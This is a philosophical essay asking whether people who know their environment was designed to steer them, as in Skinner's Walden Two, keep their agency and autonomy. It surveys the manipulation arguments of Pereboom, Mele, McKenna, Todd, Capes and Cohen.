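# Agency in an environment known to be designed by someone else

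## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Philosophers who write about free will, autonomy and political liberty share a problem about designed surroundings. An *optimised environment* is one arranged so that the people who use it will choose what its *designer* wants them to choose, or end up with what the designer wants them to have. The designer is the person, institution or machine that arranges the environment and perhaps keeps adjusting it. Supermarkets, schools, pension forms and planned towns can all be optimised environments.

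People in a designed environment often know, at least vaguely, that someone is steering them. The question is whether this knowledge undermines their capacity to run their own lives, leaves it unchanged, or helps them recover some of it. A further question is whether having a say in how the environment is arranged would make up for whatever they have lost.

*Agency* is the capacity to act on one's own reasons and thereby affect what happens. *Autonomy* is self-rule, which means that the values and decisions that move a person count as that person's own. A person can have more of one than the other. A prisoner may keep his values intact but be able to do almost nothing about them, so he keeps more of his autonomy than his agency. A devoted cult member who builds the cult's headquarters changes a good deal in the world, but the values that move her may not be her own.

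### Walden Two

*Walden Two*, a 1948 utopian novel by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes a well-known fictional case of an optimised environment. It is set in a community whose founder, T. E. Frazier, has set out to produce people who want to behave well. Frazier shows round a party of visitors that includes the narrator, Burris, who teaches psychology, and his colleague Castle, a philosopher who objects to nearly everything.

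Frazier's method, which he calls "behavioral engineering", starts in the nursery. Staff give a child of three or four a lollipop dipped in powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and promise that the child may eat it later in the day if nobody has licked it. The children learn to put the lollipop out of sight. In a later exercise they wear it round their necks for a few hours and learn to ignore it. In another lesson, a group that has come home tired and hungry from a long walk has to stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At a more advanced stage, a coin toss decides which children eat and which stand for five minutes more. All this ethical training ends by the age of six. Frazier says it aims to produce a person who can work out good conduct unaided when the time comes. He is happy to call that self-control, but he adds that "the control always rests in the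 last analysis in the hands of society".

The residents best suited to the philosophical problem would be content, have no say in choosing their rulers, and know that someone had engineered their wants. Skinner's text supports some of these details more than others.

The claim that the residents are content rests mostly on Frazier's word. He reports that jealousy and the other emotions that breed unhappiness are almost unknown in the community, and that unhappiness is too. Burris, who is fairly sympathetic, suspects that Frazier has not established the value of most of his practices by experiment and is working on faith.

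Nicolaus (1980), in *Scientocracy*, a behaviourist's defence of the system, collects the passages on the community's government. A Board of Planners runs the community, and no Planner serves for more than ten years. The Board fills each vacancy from two names supplied by the Managers, who are trained and tested specialists. The members do not elect the Managers either, since Frazier thinks lay people could not judge their ability. Castle protests that the members then have no voice whatsoever. "Nor do they wish to have," Frazier replies. When Castle asks for at least a say in changes to the constitution, Frazier answers that the people are no better placed to change it than to decide on current practices. He compares a general interest in government to a demand that everyone become familiar with the community's diesel engines. Nicolaus was arguing against a fellow behaviourist, J. L. Edleson,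 who had credited Skinner with a vision of rotating citizen planners. The passages support Nicolaus on how Planners take office.

It is harder to say how much the residents know. The children know they are having a lesson when they stand in front of the soup, and Frazier says they take it like a problem in arithmetic. He also talks openly to strangers about the whole scheme. Yet when Castle asks Mrs. Nash, who works in the nursery, whether the children who miss a picnic feel envious, she doesn't understand the question, and Frazier would rather she didn't try to. He takes her puzzlement as proof that the training works. She does not seem to have studied how the Planners shaped her feelings. A resident who fully understands the engineering and remains content is therefore something of an idealisation, although such a resident poses the problem most clearly.

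The science in the novel is partly idealised too. In his 1969 American preface, included in the Brazilian edition of *Walden II*, Skinner (1972) recalls that when he wrote the novel, experimental methods had given considerable control over the behaviour of rats and pigeons, but he only suspected they would work on people. By 1969 he thought education and psychotherapy had confirmed this, though he still knew of no real community on a scale close to the novel's. The novel is useful for testing ideas about freedom, but it isn't evidence of how people would respond to such a life.

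Frazier nevertheless calls Walden Two "the freest place on earth". The University of Western Ontario's teaching notes *Free will, B. F. Skinner "Freedom and the Science of Behavior"* describe the novel's dispute over freedom. Castle first denies that a technology of behaviour is possible. When he has to give that up, he contrasts freedom with coercion, arguing that a man in jail is not free in the way that Castle is. The reply is that "restraint is only one sort of control, and absence of restraint isn't freedom". This is awkward for Frazier's side, because absence of restraint is most of what Walden Two offers. Its Planners do not punish. They rely on positive reinforcement, arranging for good things to follow the behaviour they want, so that people come to do it gladly. Frazier therefore has a case if "free" means that nobody forces you, but if it means that nobody controls you, he has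 himself conceded that the members of Walden Two are not free.

*Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 16* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020) reproduces a later remark by Skinner that people feel free when they do what they want to do. Skinner saw the difficulty with this and asked, "But why does he want to do them?"

### Three questions about one resident

Suppose a woman grew up in Walden Two, likes her work in the dairy, and has read everything Frazier wrote about how the community produces people like her. Asking whether she is free raises several questions, which can have different answers.

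One question is whether the dairy worker's motives are her own. She wants to work in the dairy, and nobody makes her. But she knows that the Planners set out to raise people who would enjoy useful work, and that they raised her to be one. Frazier would say that this makes her no worse off than anybody else. He tells Castle that every society shapes its children before they can resist, and that most do it badly, leaving to chance what he does on purpose. "But what is the virtue of accident?" he asks. Anyone who thinks the dairy worker's wants are less her own than a farmer's daughter's has to answer that question.

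A separate question is whether her choices change what happens. In small matters they plainly do, since somebody else has to milk the cows if she moves to the laundry. Frazier also admits that residents don't get everything they want, which suggests that their wants and their surroundings don't fit together perfectly. Larger matters are less clear. Suppose she came to hate the soup lesson and refused to let her son take part. Frazier says that his staff watch for undesired consequences as any scientist watches for disturbances in an experiment. Her refusal might well lead them to alter the lesson, and in that sense she would have had an effect. But they would be treating her refusal as experimental data, and they might equally decide to alter her instead of the lesson.

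Another question is how she stands in relation to the Planners, which depends on who they are and what they could do to her, even if they never do it. Time's article on Skinner, *Skinner's Utopia*, opened with a speech in which Frazier confesses that his one fixed idea in life has been to have his own way, and that in his early experimental days he felt "a frenzied, selfish desire to dominate". A resident might reasonably want some protection against a founder like that. Nicolaus thinks she has it, because the scheme controls the Planners' behaviour as well as everyone else's, and its design makes biased control "a virtual impossibility". Even if he is right, other people built that protection and maintain it on her behalf.

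This last question needs two more terms. *Voice* is a recognised means of influencing the arrangements one lives under, such as a vote, a seat on a board, or a complaint that somebody has a duty to answer. *Exit* is leaving. The dairy worker has no voice, on Frazier's own account. Her refusal over the soup might change something, but it would not count as voice, because nobody has recognised it as a claim that they have to answer. Her upbringing complicates exit. Burris guesses that the community must gain its members' loyalty when they discover the fears and jealousies of the world outside, and Frazier is pleased with the suggestion. She could be free to leave and not want to, and the Planners might be the reason she doesn't want to.

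A man who joins a strict monastery at forty shows how much the answers can differ. He brings his motives from his earlier life but gives up most of his everyday choices. In many orders, he will also have a vote when the monks elect their next abbot. The dairy worker may have more to decide from day to day, but the Planners produced her motives and she has no vote.

### Options and wants, once and continually

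The lollipop and the soup change what children are like, but much design changes only what people find in front of them. When cafeteria staff put the salad where diners will see it first, they arrange the options without changing the appetites diners arrive with. Such arrangements are often *nudges*, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made popular. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or making it much more costly.

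When someone arranges a person's options, she can still use her own preferences to resist, as a diner does when she dislikes the cafeteria's scheme and ignores it. Shaping her wants removes that means of resistance. The dairy worker, for example, has only the preferences that the scheme gave her. The line between arranging options and shaping wants blurs over time. Nicolaus gives an example in which a scientific analysis shows that tobacco and alcohol do harm, and the community never stocks them. This removes an option for adults who already smoke and drink. Their grandchildren will never encounter tobacco or alcohol, so they will never want them or have anything to complain of.

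It also matters whether the designer ever stops changing the environment. An architect who puts an attractive staircase by the entrance and hides the lift round a corner steers people with a single, finished design. The people who use the building can work out what she intended, tell one another, and find the lift. Walden Two is never finished. Frazier warns his visitors that they will have badly misunderstood him if they think any of his practices are fixed, and in the 1969 preface Skinner urges readers to regard no practice as unalterable and to keep experimenting. Under continual adjustment, what a resident found out last year may no longer be true. The designer can also learn from residents' attempts to get round the arrangement, whereas the architect is no longer involved and cannot.

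### What there is to know about being steered

"She knows that someone is steering her" can mean several things. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue that a person can easily resist some nudges without knowing about them. They usefully distinguish the facts that a person might know, using a cafeteria as their example.

*Environmental facts* concern the surroundings in which a person chooses. For example, the healthy food is at eye level, and the rest is lower down. Anyone who looks can see this without knowing whether someone is steering her choice.

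*Effect facts* concern how those surroundings affect people's choices. For example, placing salad at eye level may influence what a diner picks, and she can see it there every day for a year without suspecting that its position affects her choice.

*Nudger facts* concern the person behind the arrangement. Somebody put the salad there to get diners to eat it, knowing that its position would make a difference. The diner learns only from these facts that the salad's position is part of another agent's plan rather than an accident.

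De Marco and Douglas add that each kind of fact comes in more and less general versions. Their other example is an application form for a driver's licence that registers the applicant as an organ donor unless he ticks a box. *General awareness* is knowing that steering goes on. The applicant has it if he knows that forms often have a default, that people tend to stay with it, and that whoever writes the form has often chosen it for that reason. He has *specific awareness* if he knows that this box makes him more likely to become a donor, and that the licensing authority set it up that way to get more donors. People can easily have a lot of general awareness and very little specific awareness. Most shoppers, for example, would agree that supermarkets try to influence them, but few could explain why the milk is placed where it is.

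People who want nudging to be open disagree about which sort of awareness it requires. De Marco and Douglas quote Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who ask governments to inform people of official efforts to exploit their weaknesses in decision-making. Fairly general information would seem to be enough for that. Luc Bovens wants a watchful person to be able to recognise each interference. Disclosure does not guarantee either sort of awareness, since a council may publish its cafeteria policy where no diner will read it. A diner who already knows about nudges may also see the purpose of the food display without the council's help.

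The children in front of the soup know an environmental fact, that hot soup is in front of them, and a nudger fact, that an adult has set this as a lesson. They probably have little idea of the third kind of fact, how a hundred such lessons will affect their capacity for envy. The imaginary dairy worker, unlike them and probably unlike Mrs. Nash, knows specific facts of all three kinds.

### Determinism and the six views

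Three more terms come from the debate on free will. *Determinism* is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. *Compatibilism* is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and *incompatibilism* is the view that they can't. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 59 per cent of philosophers who publish in English accepted compatibilism or leaned towards it. The debate bears on Frazier's question about accident, because if causes outside a person produce all her wants in any case, we need an argument to show that a planner is a worse cause than luck. A compatibilist might still think something is wrong with Walden Two, but he can't object merely because the residents' wants have causes.

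Six views compete to describe the position of the dairy worker, who knows what the Planners did and is content.

1. A life that another agent has arranged is not her own, however much she likes it.
2. Once she knows about the arrangement, choosing becomes impossible for her, or empty.
3. If she understands how she came by her wants and accepts them on reflection, she is autonomous.
4. She has agency to the extent that what happens still depends on what she chooses.
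5. Even kind Planners leave her unfree, because they could interfere with her at will.
6. A say over the arrangements would give her agency back.

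## The view that a life arranged by another agent is not one's own

On this view, the dairy worker's life is not her own because someone else decided what she would want, even though she is content and knows how Frazier's community produced her. Philosophers have developed the view mostly by asking about moral responsibility, which means deserving blame or praise for what one does. Responsibility differs somewhat from autonomy, but doubts about both come from the suspicion that if another agent decided what a person would want, her actions start with that agent and not with her.

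### Professor Plum and Ernie

The philosopher Derk Pereboom based the best-known argument of this kind on four stories about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* summarises the 2001 versions.

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him with a radio-like device. They produce his every mental state, moment by moment, including the selfish reasoning that ends in the killing.
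2. Neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They programmed him to reason in an often selfish way, and in his circumstances this reasoning is bound to end in the killing.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being whose family and community trained him rigorously to be just as selfish. He was too young at the time to prevent it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. He is exactly as selfish as before, and he kills Ms White by the same process of reasoning.

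In all four stories, Plum passes the tests for free action that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, and no irresistible desire drives him. On reflection he accepts the desire that moves him. He responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and he is generally able to govern his conduct by moral considerations. If a compatibilist proposes a further test, Pereboom can revise the stories so that Plum passes it too.

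Pereboom expects us to say that the Plum with the radio device isn't responsible for the killing. He then asks what could make the programmed Plum any different. A delay between the scientists' work and the killing hardly seems enough. Neither does replacing the odd technology with strict parents, or removing the intentions of the people who trained him. The last change leaves an ordinary man in a deterministic world, who by this reasoning isn't responsible either. Pereboom explains all four verdicts by arguing that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

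Several critics, including Demetriou (2010) in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, doubt that Plum exercises any agency of his own in the radio story. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in their survey of the debate, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, quote a newer version in which the scientists do much less. They press a button just before Plum begins to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and that reasoning leads him to kill a woman he would not otherwise have killed.

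In Alfred Mele's zygote case, by contrast, no one interferes with a living person. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and exact state of her deterministic universe, and works out which zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into someone who brings the event about. She creates that zygote. It becomes Ernie, a man with ideal self-control, who thirty years later considers whether to do what would bring about the event, judges it best, and does it. Mele is undecided about whether determinism rules out responsibility.

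De Marco and Cyr set out the argument that such stories share:

1. The person whom another agent manipulated or designed is neither free nor responsible for the action.
2. There is no difference, in anything that bears on freedom or responsibility, between that person and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible, and compatibilism is false.

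The zygote case doesn't depend on Ernie being unaware of Diana's plan. She could leave him a letter explaining everything, as long as she accounted for the letter in her calculations. Ernie would then know that she had planned his action, and he would still do it, for reasons she had made sure he would have. If her design meant that the action wasn't his own before he read the letter, it is hard to see how reading it could change that.

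This argument is hard to use against Walden Two in particular, however, because its second premise treats designed people and ordinary people alike. Patrick Todd, who defends such arguments, accepts this. In a passage quoted in Matheson's *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (2018), he writes that the manipulation "does no work in making the agent unfree" and only helps us to see that something else does. So if determinism is true and the argument succeeds, the farmer's daughter is no freer than the dairy worker, and Frazier was right that accident has no special virtue. The complaint against planners still needs a relevant difference between them and other causes, which many of the argument's opponents are also looking for.

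### Control that is no longer covert

Robert Kane thinks that free will requires some of our choices to be undetermined, and that we do make such choices. He distinguishes constraining control, in which we force people to do our bidding against their will, from "covert nonconstraining control", in which we arrange for them to want what we want while they feel that they have made up their own minds. His examples of the second kind include Walden Two, where people can do whatever they want because they have been conditioned to want only what they can have or do.

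In the passage McKenna quotes, Kane accepts that the residents are satisfied with themselves and wholehearted in what they do. He still denies that their wills are their own, because "they are not the original creators of their own ends or purposes".

This objection doesn't depend on secrecy, and "covert" is not a very good description of a community whose founder explains his methods to visitors. If the dairy worker believed she arrived at her wants unaided, reading Frazier's account corrects that belief. But learning who created her wants doesn't make her their creator, so Kane's deeper complaint still applies after the methods are disclosed.

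Learning that others have arranged one's life can still give a person something to act on. In *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*, Cyr mentions the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero discovers that other people have arranged both his surroundings and his psychology so that he will live out their plan for him. He is appalled and immediately tries to escape them. The discovery helps Truman because he can still object to the plan, but Frazier's nursery may have left the dairy worker unable to object.

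Kane also argues that people create their own ends through "self-forming actions", undetermined choices between competing efforts of will. His example is a businesswoman who sees a mugging on her way to an important meeting and has to decide whether to stop and call for help. This gives Kane a possible answer to Frazier. The farmer's daughter has probably had to settle many such conflicts, whereas Walden Two tries to raise people who have few of them. But the answer works only if her choices were undetermined at the right moments, and whether they were is an open question.

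Adding some indeterminism does not always restore responsibility either. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a gentle woman until manipulators replace her values with a killer's. It is undetermined whether she will then kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or fall unconscious. She kills one of them, and it still seems wrong to hold her responsible.

Matt King offers a case closer to Kane's theory, in which scientists implant the businesswoman's conflicting values in another woman, Beth, who might then choose either option. Cyr replies that the scientists have manipulated Beth's options without manipulating her into taking either one. He also argues that Beth fails Kane's test, which requires a person to control each of her competing efforts. Kane compares this control to the kind described by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person must have taken responsibility for the way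 she makes decisions. She must see herself as someone whose choices have effects and whom others may fairly praise or blame, and she must base this view on the evidence.

In Fischer and Ravizza's example, Judith punches her best friend because a scientist has given her an extremely strong desire to do so. Judith doesn't know about the scientist, so she has not taken responsibility for acting in this way. Secrecy therefore matters on their account. Telling Judith after the punch would not make her responsible for it, but it would remove an obstacle to her later actions being her own.

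### The hard-line reply

Some compatibilists give the *hard-line* reply, rejecting the argument's first premise and accepting that the manipulated person may be responsible. Harry Frankfurt took a very pure version of this position. He held that how freely a person acts depends only on what is going on in his head at about the time he chooses, not on the origin of the conditions that led to his choice.

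McKenna is more cautious. In *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008) and again in the later paper, he takes Pereboom's stories in reverse order. He starts with the Plum who had a normal upbringing, who can feel remorse, pride and resentment, and is as much a member of the moral community as anyone we might meet. Someone who hasn't yet decided whether determinism rules out responsibility should leave open whether this Plum is responsible. Since Pereboom himself says that no relevant difference separates each story from the next, we should leave the question open for the Plum with the radio device too. McKenna claims only that we can't be sure this second Plum isn't responsible, which is enough to put the first premise in doubt.

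Pereboom objects that an open-minded inquirer should let a clear case settle an unclear one, and that the manipulation cases are much clearer than the ordinary one. McKenna agrees that the manipulation cases should sway us somewhat, but thinks that real lives should count as evidence on the other side. He describes Ann, whose early childhood was shaped by a parent's slow death in the early days of chemotherapy. The experience left her believing that life should not be wasted. She never chose this influence, yet she regards it as a source of her autonomy, and most people would call her free and responsible. Pereboom admits that having to deny this counts against his position.

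Ann's case is good evidence that a person's values can be her own after an upbringing nobody chose. It is weaker evidence about Walden Two because, as McKenna notes, no one brought about the events of Ann's upbringing in order to shape her.

Some philosophers look for a position between full responsibility and none. McKenna has suggested that people manipulated in mid-life are fully responsible for what they do afterwards but, unlike the rest of us, not for the characters they act from. Cyr argues that compatibilists should accept reduced responsibility in some of these cases. Todd argues that this sort of concession refutes compatibilism, since if Ernie deserves even slightly less blame because of how he came about, so does everyone in a deterministic world. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney have both answered that compatibilists can accept the reduction without giving up their view.

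Fischer's suggestion bears most directly on whether a life is one's own. He thinks that when we excuse people like Plum, we are actually noticing their lack of autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If he is right, the dairy worker may deserve full credit for her work even though the life is not her own. The hard-line reply could then successfully defend responsibility without answering the complaint about Walden Two.

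### Going round a person's reasoning, or through it

*Soft-line* replies accept that the manipulated person isn't responsible but reject the second premise, so they need to identify a difference between her and the rest of us. A popular candidate is *bypassing*, in which a person acquires a value or desire in a way that avoids her own capacities to assess, endorse, keep or change it.

Mele's cases of Chuck and Sally show why this view is attractive. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he had mixed feelings about cruelty and freely set out to get rid of them. Sally was one of the gentlest people alive until last night, when psychologists erased her values as she slept and implanted a copy of Chuck's. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill a neighbour, reflects, finds the desire entirely in line with her new values, and kills him. Chuck and Sally may reason alike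 when they act, yet many people blame only Chuck, because he used his own capacities to become what he is, while the psychologists bypassed Sally's.

Bypassing can't always remove responsibility, since many everyday influences probably bypass our judgement. Mele also describes Carl, who has promised himself that he will give up snacks for six months. Once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a medium-strength urge to eat one. Carl can always resist, but he gives in about one time in twenty. It seems absurd to excuse him on those occasions merely because a manipulator caused the urges.

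Mele's own condition is therefore narrow. As De Marco (2022) sets it out in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, a person is not directly responsible for an action if all of the following are true. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values. Then, very recently and without her consent, a bypassing process suddenly and radically transformed them. As a result, she either cannot do otherwise or can do so only because of the new values.

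Sally meets this description, but the dairy worker doesn't, because the Planners started when she was small and had no long-standing values for them to erase. Ernie doesn't meet it either, since Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. McKenna thinks soft-line replies will always run into this kind of problem, because the incompatibilist can keep adjusting the story until the manipulated person passes whatever test the compatibilist has set. Bypassing seems to me to explain much less about a planned childhood than about a night of brainwashing.

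An earlier part of Mele's theory may bear more directly on ownership. It holds that a person does not have an attitude autonomously if she is compelled to have it. Roughly, she is compelled if the attitude arose in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life, she did not arrange the bypassing, and she is practically unable to shed the attitude. De Marco stresses that she can still be responsible for acting on it. By Mele's standard, the dairy worker's liking for useful work could be her own if she had some real ability to reconsider it and give it up.

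Surroundings that influence a person through their own reasoning look much less like brainwashing. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, imagines that Charlie takes his friend Linus to dinner. Linus has a weakness for sweets and is trying to lose weight, and Charlie knows there is an excellent ice cream shop next door to the restaurant. Linus predictably goes in. Charlie has arranged the evening, but he has not changed Linus's values or judgement, and King thinks Linus can be wholly responsible for breaking his diet.

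Most arrangements of options are like Charlie's. A designer who relies on a shopper's inattention may be more like Carl's manipulator, though the shopper can usually still resist. A designer who raises children to have certain wants is most like the community that trained Plum, and the view is strongest in this case.

### A planner, a storm and a machine

*Manipulator-focused* replies attribute the difference to another agent's will. They fit the complaint against Walden Two very well because they directly explain why a planner is worse than an accident. The usual test is to remove the planner and see whether the judgement changes.

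In one such case, Natalie is as gentle as Sally was until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house at night and changes her in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. If she isn't responsible, it can't be because someone manipulated her. Matheson uses such cases to argue against a rule that excuses people under another agent's covert control. To excuse Natalie, the rule would also have to cover mindless forces, and he thinks it would then look invented to get the right answer.

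Xiaofei Liu disagrees. In his *machine induction* case, a machine that no agent designed or controls sends out random radio signals that give Plum his character and values and prompt particular thoughts. He plans and carries out the killing under their influence. Liu thinks this Plum is no different from anyone else in a deterministic world and is therefore responsible. He also thinks bypassing theorists must either excuse Plum, and with him everyone whose actions are causally determined, or hold him responsible and so take the hard line.

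De Marco answers that whether Plum is responsible depends on what the signals do. If Plum's settled values had ruled out even wanting to kill White, and the signals suddenly replaced those values, then Mele's condition excuses him. Bypassing theorists need not excuse everyone, because most people's values don't change like that. But if the signals only add some influence to a mind that otherwise works normally, Plum may be as responsible as Carl.

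I find De Marco's answer persuasive, and it means that an accident can deprive a person of her values as thoroughly as a planner can. But a planner may still make things worse. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed in 2017 that the source of an action is, roughly, the earlier cause to which the action is most reliably tied across different circumstances. If conditions had been different, Diana would have made a different zygote to get the same result, whereas a storm would not have adjusted. The event therefore depends more reliably on her intention than on Ernie's character, and she is its source. This explains why continual adjustment is worrying, since a planner who corrects every departure ties the result more tightly to the plan.

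Their account can also cover some cases without a manipulator, which weakens the objection from storms and machines. In 2023 they added that Diana's perfect foresight is impossible even in a deterministic world, and that arguments relying on it therefore fail. De Marco and Cyr point out that manipulated people can still seem not responsible in stories with a small element of chance, where perfect prediction isn't possible.

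De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, treat these theories as a family and raise new cases against them, in addition to the familiar ones involving natural forces. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (forthcoming as of late 2024), argues that when one agent directly manipulates another, the resulting behaviour is not an exercise of the victim's intentional agency at all, because its causal route is deviant, running through someone else's agency. This may well be right about the Plum with the radio device, but it is much harder to apply to a woman who gets up, thinks about her day and goes to the dairy, long after she has left the nursery.

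### Whether the designer may blame the person designed

Todd (2012), in *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, turns from what we may say about manipulated people to what their manipulators may say. He imagines that God designs a deterministic world, including a murder that Ernie will commit for selfish reasons. It would be very odd for God then to blame Ernie for playing his part perfectly. King lays out Todd's argument in this way:

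1. If God determines everything we do, he cannot blame us for our wrong actions, even if we meet every compatibilist condition for responsibility.
2. The best explanation of this is incompatibilism.
3. So incompatibilism is true.

A compatibilist will want to say that Ernie deserves blame but that God lacks the *standing* to blame him, as a liar lacks the standing to condemn other people's lies. Todd replies that a person involved in someone else's wrongdoing loses this standing only if the involvement was itself wrong or reduced the wrongdoer's free will. Todd supposes that God's plan produces the best possible world, so God's involvement was not wrong. On compatibilist assumptions, it also left Ernie's free will intact.

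King thinks the case of Linus and Charlie refutes this. Charlie may have had a decent reason for choosing the restaurant, and Linus's freedom is unaffected, yet Linus could fairly resent being scolded by Charlie, who brought him there. King also observes that if Ernie weren't responsible, it would be inappropriate for *anyone* to blame him. Todd's explanation therefore doesn't account for what is peculiar about God blaming him.

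Capes's *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* (forthcoming in 2024) explains more fully what Charlie's position lacks. In his example, the mob has kidnapped Jen's children and will release them only if she gets someone to hit her in anger. Jen, a psychologist, insults her patient George about his appearance, which she knows he is sensitive about, until he slaps her. Capes stipulates that nothing determined George to slap her and that he deserves some blame. But Jen wanted the slap and did all she could to bring it about, so she can't condemn it in good faith. This explanation doesn't depend on incompatibilism, which is more telling because Capes is an incompatibilist.

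This seems to me to better explain what is wrong with the designer's blame, and it leaves open whether the designed person's actions are her own. It also depends on what the designer wanted. If Frazier had raised the dairy worker to steal, he could not honestly condemn her for stealing. But if she steals despite everything the Planners did to prevent it, she cannot use Capes's argument against their blame.

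## The view that knowing about the arrangement makes choice impossible or empty

On the second view, knowing about the arrangement is itself harmful, so Diana would harm Ernie by leaving him her letter. One argument for this, from recent work on free will, is that a person who knows about the arrangement can no longer deliberate rationally. An older argument, from Immanuel Kant, is that she could deliberate and would even choose correctly, but her choices would be worth nothing. The two arguments rest on very different assumptions about the designer.

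### Betty and the two buttons

Cohen (2018), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, imagines a woman called Betty with two buttons in front of her. Pressing the left one gives her $1,000, and pressing the right one gives the money to the charity Oxfam instead. Betty has debts and badly wants the money, but she believes Oxfam would use it to help people far worse off than she is.

She also believes that a team of neuroscientists can influence her brain with a radio-like device, and that they have already tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. She doesn't know how the coin landed. While she deliberates, they will briefly make her either more or less selfish, and this will settle her decision. The scientists will not alter her judgement about what she has most reason to do, but that judgement won't affect which button she presses. She will press the left button if they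 make her more selfish, even if she has concluded that Oxfam should have the money, and the right button if they make her less selfish, even if she has concluded that she should keep it.

Cohen's opponents think that people can deliberate rationally while believing that causes beyond their control determine what they do. They have proposed various conditions for rational deliberation, and the main ones are these:

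- *No inconsistent beliefs.* The person's beliefs about the decision must not contradict one another. Billy believes he can't fly to Mars. If he deliberates about flying there, he fails this condition, because deliberating commits him to thinking that he might be able to.
- *An open future, as far as she knows.* She must not already believe that she will take one of the options, and her other beliefs must not rule any of them out.
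- *Deliberation that makes a difference.* In Derk Pereboom's version, she must believe that if she judged an option best, then under normal conditions she would take it on the basis of her deliberation.

An example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen shows why the last condition is needed. A man in a room with two doors knows that one is locked, but not which, so the future is open as far as he knows. He can deliberate about which handle to try, but he can't rationally deliberate about which door to open, because nothing he decides will affect which one is locked. Someone who believes in determinism isn't normally in his position. She thinks earlier causes have fixed what she will do, but she can also think they work through her deliberation, so she would act differently if she judged differently.

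Cohen argues that Betty meets all the conditions, including the last, even though she knows about the coin. He points out that people often deliberate while suspecting that they won't act on their conclusions. Brian, for example, is supervising a children's birthday party when a friend texts to ask for help moving furniture that evening. He thinks he ought to help, but he knows that the party may leave him feeling selfish enough to refuse, and he can still deliberate about whether to help. According to Cohen, Betty expects the same sort of influence from a different source. Conditions in which she might act against her judgement aren't normal ones, so she can consistently believe what Pereboom requires about normal conditions.

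Cohen nevertheless thinks that Betty can't deliberate rationally. He compares her to Alex, who is watching a live billiards match on television. The next player will pocket one of two balls. Alex knows that he can't affect the shot, so he can't rationally deliberate about which ball to let drop. Cohen concludes that a person can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit an event if she believes that someone else's action will settle whether it happens and that she can't contribute to that action. Betty believes that the scientists' decision will settle whether she presses the button, and that she can't contribute to that decision.

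Cohen then varies the story, as Pereboom varied Professor Plum's. In the later versions, Betty believes that scientists programmed her at the start of her life, or that her community trained her before she could prevent it, or simply that determinism is true and she is an ordinary person. Cohen finds no relevant difference between these beliefs and concludes that she cannot deliberate rationally while holding any of them. The Betty whose community trained her closely resembles the dairy worker.

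The argument assumes that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise, and that an ideally rational deliberator has no false beliefs on this point. Cohen says his conclusion would be extremely hard to defend without the assumption. He thinks he can rely on it because many of his opponents have tried to defend their position while granting it. But compatibilists who think people can do otherwise in a deterministic world have no reason to accept it.

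The argument also doesn't depend much on there being a designer. Cohen thinks it would be strange if Betty became able to deliberate on learning that the neuroscientists were mindless "zombies" with no conscious intentions. For him, the obstacle is her belief that causes beyond her control determine her action. If he is right, a farmer's daughter who comes to believe in determinism is no better able to deliberate than a dairy worker who has read Frazier.

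### Whether Betty's thinking does anything

Caruso (2020) opens *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* by describing how he decided what to wear that morning, after thinking about the weather and the people he might meet. He believed throughout that conditions beyond his control determined his decision. He says he is more certain that he deliberated while believing this than he could be of any philosophical argument against it. But Cohen can accept that Caruso deliberated and still deny that he was fully rational, so the example doesn't settle much.

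Caruso's main reply is that Betty's case differs from Alex's. Nothing Alex thinks or does is part of the causal chain from the player's shot to the pocketed ball, but Betty's decision is part of the chain from the coin toss to the pressed button, since the scientists get the button pressed by getting her to decide to press it. For Caruso, a person has the influence that rational deliberation requires if the causes of her action pass through her own agency and the action results from her decision. Cohen anticipated this reply and considered making an exception to his principle for events that concern the deliberator's own decisions. He rejected the exception as ad hoc but didn't expect his opponents to agree, and Caruso doesn't think it is ad hoc.

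Cohen thinks his argument and Pereboom's about responsibility succeed or fail together, because both depend on the same kind of control. Caruso accepts Pereboom's conclusion that determinism is incompatible with deserving blame, but he thinks deserving blame in this sense takes much more control than deliberating does. So on his view, Betty could sensibly consider which button to press without deserving blame for keeping the money.

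Caruso is right that Betty differs from Alex, but his standard seems too low for the Betty with the radio device. Her decision is part of the causal chain, but her judgement about who should have the money makes no difference to which button she presses. In this she is like the man with the locked door. Dana Nelkin also thinks that believers in determinism can deliberate rationally, but she agrees with Cohen that someone who learns of such manipulation can't.

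A better reply to Cohen is that this Betty fails the condition about making a difference, because she knows that her conclusion won't determine anything, whereas Brian thinks his may well determine what he does that evening. Cohen's point about normal conditions shows that she meets Pereboom's condition as worded, but the condition was supposed to exclude people whose thinking has no effect on what they do.

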